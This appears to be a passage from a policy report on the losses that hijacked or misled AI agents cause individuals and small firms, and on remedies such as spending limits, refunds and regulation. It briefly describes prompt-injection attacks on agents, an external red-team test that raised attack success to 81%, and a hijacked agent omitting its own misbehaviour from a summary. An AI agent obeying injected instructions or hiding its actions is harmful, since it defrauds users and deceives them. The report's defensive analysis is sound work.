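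Comparing existing accounts would mislead, partly because a security team finds problems that would otherwise go unrecorded. In Verizon's data, the median large organization detected 48 text-message phishing campaigns against its mobile devices in a year, and the median smaller one detected 12. Verizon says it could see these attacks only because the organizations managed the phones. An employee's own phone might receive just as many without adding to the count. Similarly, a company with good logs could report ten hijacked agents while a thousand individual subscribers report none, even if the subscribers had more.

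The organizations also differ. A bank with a large security team attracts more skilled attackers than a bakery does, which makes security teams look less effective than they are. The bank probably also trains its staff and updates its software promptly, so the team's agent controls get credit for some of the protection those practices provide, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The same problem affects a widely repeated IBM figure. NeoGuard cites IBM's 2025 finding that breaches cost about $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of unsanctioned AI use. The AI use might cause the extra cost, but so might whatever allowed that use to spread. For example, a company that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may also not know which servers it owns. IBM's figure covers AI in general, so it is even weaker evidence about agents.

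An organization's security team also may not have addressed agents yet. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM’s 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* reports that only 46% of organizations secure the non-human identities in their AI work. These are the keys and accounts that software uses to log in to other software, like the token that let attackers into Vercel. Any study comparing companies with and without security teams would therefore count many unprepared companies as protected.

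The argument that security teams protect organizations rests mainly on how their controls work, though a few incidents also support it. For example, if a security team blocks a website, an agent that obeys the block cannot send a customer's details there, which is clear without a trial. How much money such controls save in an ordinary year remains an open question.

### Small firms

A firm with six employees faces many of the same risks as a larger organization but has few of its defenses. An accounting practice of that size may hold tax returns for several hundred clients, and each return contains enough information to steal someone's identity. A practice on ChatGPT Business got Atlas by default, and its administrator still cannot open employees' chats. The practice also has weaker rights to a bank refund than its employees have on their personal accounts.

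Small firms do suffer many attacks. Verizon recorded 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized organizations, which it defines as those with fewer than 1,000 employees. Where Verizon knew the victim's size, these organizations made up about 96% of the victims of ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays.

Verizon concludes that ransomware affects small organizations disproportionately. The 96% figure alone does not show this, because well over 99% of American firms have fewer than 1,000 employees, and the share would be even higher if every firm were equally likely to be a victim. Large firms may attract more attacks, or may be more likely to appear in the records. Verizon's category is also too broad to be much use for judging the accounting practice's risk, since it includes companies with 900 employees, which can easily afford a security team.

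Verizon describes many of these attacks as opportunistic. The criminals try a large number of organizations, without caring much who they are, and succeed against those whose passwords have been stolen or whose equipment is outdated. Mass-mailed prompt injections would reach the accounting practice in the same way, so its small size would not protect it much.

Small firms also depend heavily on other companies' security. Third parties were involved in 55% of their breaches, compared with 48% of all breaches. Verizon (2026) stresses vetting partners in its guidance for small businesses. A six-person firm can check that OpenAI has a SOC 2 report, but it cannot expect to negotiate over OpenAI's answers to a security questionnaire.

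Being small has a few advantages. The owner of a small firm can find out which agents people use by asking them, and can change the rules the same day. The firm may also have only one or two accounts with access to its money. But the owner has to think of doing these things, usually while also running the business. Unapproved use is also hard to define in a firm where nobody has ever been asked to approve anything.

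### An invented comparison of losses

Whether a security team makes an organization safer than an individual depends on what "safer" means. An organization can be less likely to suffer a loss and more likely to recover, but lose more when a loss happens. Invented figures can help separate these three differences, though real rates could be far higher or lower.

Suppose 1,000 individuals each have a 1% chance of losing $2,000 to an agent's mistake or hijacking in a year. A company has 1,000 employees with agents, and thanks to its security team, the chance of a loss is only 0.2% for each seat. But its agents can reach customer records and company bank accounts, so each loss costs $500,000. The expected loss is the number of people multiplied by the chance of a loss and the size of the loss:

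- Individuals: 1,000 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $20,000
- Company: 1,000 × 0.002 × $500,000 = $1,000,000

The table adds a six-person firm with an individual's chance of a loss and more valuable data.

| Invented figures for one year | 1,000 individuals | Company with 1,000 seats | Firm with 6 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss per person or seat | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Size of each loss | $2,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
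| Expected number of losses | 10 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Expected total loss | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss per person or seat | $20 | $1,000 | $500 |

The company's agents are one-fifth as likely to cause a loss as the individuals' agents, but the company's expected loss is 50 times as large. To match the individuals' expected loss of $20,000, its security team would have to reduce the chance of a loss to one in 25,000 per seat.

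The security team still reduces the company's expected losses. If the company's agents were as likely to cause a loss as the individuals' were, it would expect to lose $5 million a year, so in this example the team saves it $4 million. If the team also noticed leaks early enough to halve their cost, the expected loss would fall by another $500,000, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

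The calculation treats each loss as independent, but agents at the same company share settings. One careless change by an administrator could expose all 1,000 seats on the same day. The company would then have more years with few or no losses and some much worse years, even if the average stayed at $1 million. A flaw in the agent itself could also affect many individual subscribers at once.

The totals also depend on how many people have the agent. If a developer released it to ten million individuals with these odds, together they would lose $200 million a year, the same as 200 such companies would. Each victim would still lose only $2,000, and few of the losses would make the news.

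The comparison reverses again when we consider ability to recover. A company with $300 million in annual revenue could absorb a $1 million loss, which is a third of 1% of that revenue, and it may have insurance. Ten of the individuals would lose $2,000 each, and some of them could not easily absorb it.

The six-person firm has the smallest expected loss in the table, at $3,000, but that figure is an average. In a typical year, about 16 out of 17 such firms would lose nothing, and the other would lose $50,000, which could be most of its annual profit.

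## What would reduce the risk that individuals carry?

Safe defaults would probably help individuals most, especially limits that still work after someone has misled the agent. Refund rules would help people recover from the losses those limits don't prevent. Small pilots, security laws and outside tests could also help, but more slowly or less directly.

People buy agents to save time, so few will spend an evening configuring one. A good test of any remedy is whether it would help someone who never opens the settings, such as a bus driver on a $20 plan who connects an agent to his email and payment card.

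### Reading without acting

A developer can let an agent see an account but not change it. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT's personal finance tools can analyze balances and transactions from more than 12,000 institutions but cannot move money. The bus driver gets this protection automatically. But the agent can't pay a bill for him, and read-only access doesn't stop leaks if the agent can also send information elsewhere.

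For other connected apps, ChatGPT's default is "Allow low-risk actions". According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, this setting lets ChatGPT approve minor actions automatically, while riskier ones may fail or need the user's confirmation. The page's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

In September 2026, OpenAI applied this default to new connections to its Health feature, so ChatGPT no longer asks each time before using someone's health data. OpenAI said it did this because more than 70% of Health users had already turned off the prompts. That is good evidence of what most users prefer, but new users who want the prompts now have to find the setting. ChatGPT still asks before more sensitive steps, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

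Individuals can also give ChatGPT more freedom than employees can. On some personal accounts, the approval prompt includes an "Always allow" button, which lets ChatGPT take supported actions in that app without asking again. OpenAI doesn't offer this button to members of managed workspaces. The bus driver could therefore remove a safeguard with one tap. OpenAI withholds the button for actions that need additional safety review, and it could also make the permission expire after a month.

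OpenAI is stricter about files on a user's computer. By default, ChatGPT's desktop app can edit files only in its own workspace and asks before going further. OpenAI's *Permission modes* describes a "full access" mode that lets ChatGPT edit any file and run commands without approval. Users have to enable that mode in the settings before they can select it, so the bus driver is unlikely to turn it on by accident.

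### Separate sessions and spending limits

If an agent runs outside its owner's browser session, an attacker who takes control of it can reach only the accounts the owner has given it. OpenAI's dots have this separation from the start because they run in the cloud. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts, and Custom Rules that users can set for their own dots. The check helps even subscribers who never write any rules.

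The separation weakens as people give their dots more logins. Since December 2, dots have been able to sign in to websites with passwords saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's password manager, if the user agrees. A stricter design would give the dot one login for one task and then end the session. Users would have to approve more sign-ins, and some would probably stop reading the requests.

ChatGPT Wallet's security check before every purchase is a good example of a protective default. But Wallet is three weeks old, and there is little evidence yet of how often people approve purchases they should have refused.

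A limit on the payment works even if the user isn't watching closely. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a payment token that works once, up to a maximum amount, and then expires. If someone approves $1,400 to pay a roofer, the roofer cannot use the token to charge $14,000 or to charge again next month. The payment company enforces the limit, so an attacker cannot remove it by misleading the agent.

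OpenAI plans to let people approve purchases in advance, which will make limits even more important. The company promises "enhanced safeguards" for these purchases, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

For the bus driver, the default limit will matter more than the range of limits he could choose. Suppose the default lets a dot spend $100 a week without asking. If he notices a fraud after four weeks, he has lost at most $400, whereas an agent with no limit could have spent $2,000 on the first day. He can still buy a refrigerator by approving that purchase separately, so the limit is only a small inconvenience.

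### Which enterprise controls could individuals have?

Individuals already have a simple version of an audit log. Ortiz reports that a new activity view shows what a dot is doing in the background and lets its owner stop or redirect it. Keverenge adds that owners can see finished tasks and remove ones they no longer need. In September, OpenAI also gave users a security history that lists sign-ins and changes to security settings. That history could show a thief logging in, but not a dot forwarding a private email.

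The bus driver has to go and look for all these records. A weekly message listing what his agent bought, sent and shared would be more likely to reach him. Ordinary software should compile it from the logs, because a hijacked agent could leave its own misbehavior out of a summary.

Several other controls that organizations use could also work for individuals.

| Enterprise control | Possible version for individuals | What the user must do |
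|---|---|---|
| Site blocklist | The developer blocks known scam sites from the start | Nothing |
| Permissions by role | The agent starts with read-only access and asks when a task needs more | Approve extra access |
| Data-loss prevention | The agent stops before sending card or medical details to a new address | Read the warning |
| Audit log | A weekly summary in plain English | Read the summary |
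| Second approval for large payments | A relative confirms payments above a chosen amount | Choose someone and set the amount |
| Site allowlist | The agent buys only from shops the user has listed | Make and update the list |

The first three could be on by default, and the developer could send the weekly summary automatically. A relative's approval might work well for someone who already gets help with money, but it lets the relative see that person's spending and could enable financial abuse.

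The employee who investigates an alert is harder to replace. A company's security staff can spend an afternoon finding out why an agent visited a website. A developer would need a large support team to do the same for millions of subscribers, and a $20 monthly fee would pay for only a few minutes of that team's time per subscriber.

### Small pilots with published conditions

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome pilot began with 1,000 volunteers and expanded in stages. A policy could require a similarly capped pilot for every new agent, with published conditions for expanding it. Developers could also promise to reimburse testers for their losses. Under the invented figures used earlier, reimbursing 1,000 individuals would cost about $20,000 a year, a trivial amount for a company such as OpenAI.

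A cap limits how many people an early fault can harm, and it protects those outside the pilot, such as the bus driver. But a small pilot can miss rare problems. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000 each month. In a three-month pilot with 1,000 people, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 26%. If the developer then releases the agent to ten million people, the fault will affect about 1,000 of them every month. Widening access in several steps would catch more faults than one pilot followed by a full release.

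Releasing a feature to organizations first wouldn't necessarily keep the first group of users small, since one company can have 100,000 employees. The company's logs might reveal faults sooner, but the developer would learn less about how agents fail in a household, where nobody maintains a list of approved suppliers.

### What if people use something riskier while they wait?

Delaying agent features keeps useful tools from people. Someone who struggles to use a mouse may get more from an agent than a large company would, and an agent that chases refunds is more valuable to a household on a tight budget. Ortiz, who had been skeptical of agents, writes that her dot's unprompted observations "honestly amazed" her. This is only one reporter's experience, but developers should give some weight to individuals' access when they decide how long to wait.

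People who cannot get a dot may also turn to a less protected agent. Keverenge points out that Meta's Muse can watch eBay listings or flag missed emails for free. A more adventurous person might install OpenClaw on a computer that holds all their files.

How much this matters depends on how many people switch and how much riskier the substitute is. Suppose the delayed agent would have given each person a 1% chance of a loss, and the substitute gives each person who switches a 5% chance. The delay reduces total losses only if fewer than one person in five switches. If the substitute is as safe as the delayed agent, the delay reduces losses as long as some people wait.

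There are no good figures on how many people switched while they waited for dots. The argument is strongest against long delays for products with popular rivals, and weak against a pilot of a few weeks. It also applies to default settings, because an agent that asks for approval every two minutes could drive people to one that never asks.

### Giving defenders access first

Developers sometimes give a model first to people who protect computer systems. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations, including power, water and healthcare providers.

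This gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers have similar models. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. The bus driver benefits without knowing about the project if the makers of his phone and browser fix their products in time. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

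OpenAI started its cybersecurity program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. The program verifies people's identities before giving them models with fewer restrictions on security work. Both individual researchers and companies can apply. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, but it planned wider access within days and did not describe those organizations as defenders.

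Critics can fairly object that these programs concentrate power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the original partners as more than 40 of the world's biggest technology companies. These companies got a valuable tool before their smaller rivals, and a private company decided who qualified. Anthropic responds that flaws in widely used software endanger the most people. It estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

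Small organizations mostly have to wait. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need such capabilities. If that means at least 200,000, the first 200 partners were at most one in 1,000 of them. Anthropic plans to admit many more organizations for specific defensive tasks. It also committed to donate $4 million to open-source security organizations and provide up to $100 million in usage credits for the project, so the benefits extend beyond the partners.

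Giving defenders access first suits dangerous models much better than everyday agents. The main worry about Mythos is that its user might attack other people, so it makes sense to choose users carefully. With a shopping agent, the user is the likely victim, so giving the agent to a power company first does not protect an individual subscriber's inbox.

An early-access program for everyday agents could include people who know how consumers lose money, such as banks' fraud teams and consumer groups. Constantin reports that OpenAI is already working with four fraud-detection companies so that legitimate Wallet purchases go through. The same companies might learn to recognize a hijacked agent before OpenAI offers Wallet more widely.

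### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other rules apply from December 11, 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

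From that date, Annex I of the Act will require products to have a "secure by default configuration". Only a business that orders a tailor-made product can agree to something else. This is the part of the Act that would help the bus driver most if he lived in the EU, because he wouldn't have to configure anything.

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends on how people use it. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance is not binding, but regulators will probably follow it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that installed apps and browser extensions are covered, while a service used only through a website generally is not, unless it supports a covered product. Claude in Chrome is an extension, so the Act covers it. The ChatGPT phone app is covered too, and the cloud computer behind a dot may count as part of the app. Someone who uses the same dot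 only through the website would probably benefit anyway, since OpenAI has little reason to run a less secure version for them.

Browsers face stricter rules than most software. A developer must generally follow an approved European standard or have an outside body assess its browser. ETSI, a European standards organization, is drafting the standard, which includes a section on secure defaults. A speaker in *The Cyber Resilience Act and web browsers* says it should cover standalone and embedded browsers, "including with AI elements". Following the standard is voluntary, as ETSI notes, but it would spare many developers the outside assessment.

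It is unclear how the Act will treat prompt injection. Annex I also requires products to have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses an attacker could use under practical conditions. If susceptibility to hidden instructions counts, every browser agent might break the rule, because no developer can fully prevent such attacks. But excluding it would leave out the weakness that most distinguishes agents from ordinary software. Regulators could compromise by requiring developers to limit what a misled agent can do.

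According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the Cyber Resilience Act generally covers products already on the market before December 11, 2027 only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Frequently updated products may soon lose this exemption, as with the Product Liability Directive.

Regulation can also delay access. Ortiz says dots arrived later in Europe because OpenAI needed extra time to get regulatory approvals. Some subscribers there may have used other agents in the meantime.

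### Loyalty and refunds

A duty of loyalty would require an agent's developer to put the user's interests before its own when the two conflict. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed such a duty for companies that hold people's data. Senator Brian Schatz included a version in his Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, which Congress did not pass.

For agents, the duty would matter most in shopping. Meta plans to take a share of Muse's transactions, which could tempt it to favor sellers who pay more. OpenAI was not taking a cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but that could change. The bus driver can't tell whether his agent chose a laptop because it was good or because the seller paid a commission, so a legal duty could protect him in a way that a setting can't.

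Loyalty is a vague standard, though. A court would have to decide whether recommending a slightly more expensive shop with better delivery was disloyal. Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticized a similar proposal partly because company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. A narrower ban on undisclosed commissions would be easier to enforce. Neither rule would do much about prompt injection, because a loyal developer can still make an agent that strangers can mislead.

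Refund rules can reduce what individuals lose to fraud. Britain's refund rules for people tricked into sending bank transfers could be a model if regulators made clear that deceiving someone's agent counts as deceiving that person. In the United States, the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill, would have extended consumers' rights to payments that fraudsters trick them into making, but it lapsed. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should refund customers when a fraudster impersonates their bank, but this would not help someone whose agent pays a fake laptop seller.

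If banks had to refund losses caused by agents, they would object that they didn't build the agents. They might also block more of them, as some banks and shops already do. Some customers would blame an agent for purchases they regretted. Developers could pay instead, since they can do the most to make agents safer. If 1% of subscribers each lost $2,000 a year, full refunds would cost about $1.67 per subscriber per month, or 8% of a $20 plan. A developer could halve that cost by halving the number of losses.

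The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would use liability in a similar way. It would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and restrict contract terms that developers use to avoid liability. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law, the bus driver would have to sue to benefit directly, so a quick refund would be worth more to him.

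### Outside testing and incident reports

Outside testers can find weaknesses that a developer's tests or older benchmarks miss. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported testing an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but new attacks designed for the test raised the rate to 81%. In January 2026, the institute, by then renamed, asked the public for advice on securing agents, and the next month it began an initiative on agent standards.

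Consumer groups could make such results useful to buyers. Consumer Reports has been working with Stanford researchers on Loyal Agents, a project on how to design and evaluate agents that serve consumers. A safety rating for agents would have to cover the model and the rest of the product, including its spending limits.

Developers already hire outside testers for some features. Before it let people text their dots, OpenAI had outside security firms try to break in, but its announcement did not include the results. Publishing such results would let people compare products, although a rating could be out of date within weeks of a new model's release. Developers might also train their agents to pass the tests without making them much safer against other attacks.

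The bus driver probably won't look up an agent's rating. Tests would still help him if a bad score delayed a launch, or if app stores and banks refused to work with agents that failed.

Incident reports could reveal problems that tests miss. NCSC Ireland, the country's cybersecurity center, notes in its *EU Cyber Resilience Act* guide that the act's reporting duties began more than a year before its full technical rules. The duties also apply to older products, but Addleshaw Goddard explains that manufacturers must report problems they know about but don't have to search all their old products for others. Frauds that customers report only to their banks may therefore go uncounted.

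Card networks could help fill this gap. They issue the tokens that Wallet uses, so they may be able to identify its purchases and count the ones that customers dispute. A published rate, such as disputes per 10,000 agent purchases, would give the first good evidence of how often people lose money this way. The bus driver would only have to dispute the charge, which he would do anyway. The rate would not include leaked emails or losses that nobody noticed, and a few malicious customers could inflate it.

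### Would it help someone who never opens the settings?

| Remedy | Would it help the bus driver? | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access by default | Yes | The agent can do less | Leaked information |
| Default spending limit | Yes | More approvals for large purchases | Small frauds |
| Approval for every payment | Yes, if he reads it | Time and attention | Convincing fakes |
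| Activity records | Only if the developer sends them to him | More messages to read | Losses before he reads them |
| Small pilots | Yes, by catching some faults before he joins | Later access | Rare faults |
| Defenders-first access | Indirectly, through safer software | Unequal access | Most faults in everyday agents |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, in the EU, from December 2027 | Compliance work and possible delays | Possibly prompt injection |
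| Duty of loyalty | Yes, if regulators enforce it | Legal uncertainty | Attacks by strangers |
| Refunds | Yes, if he notices the loss | Higher prices or more blocked agents | Privacy losses |
| Ratings and incident reports | Indirectly | Testing and reporting work | New or unreported attacks |

Spending limits are the most promising place to start, because developers can add them without a new law and the payment company can enforce them. Refunds would cover losses from convincing frauds that stay within those limits, and would give whoever pays the refunds a reason to choose safer defaults.

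Privacy is harder to protect than money because once a stranger has read an email, nobody can undo it the way a bank can return $2,000. The best protection is to give an agent access to fewer accounts, which also makes it less useful. An agent has to read mail to sort it, so no default setting can remove this risk entirely.
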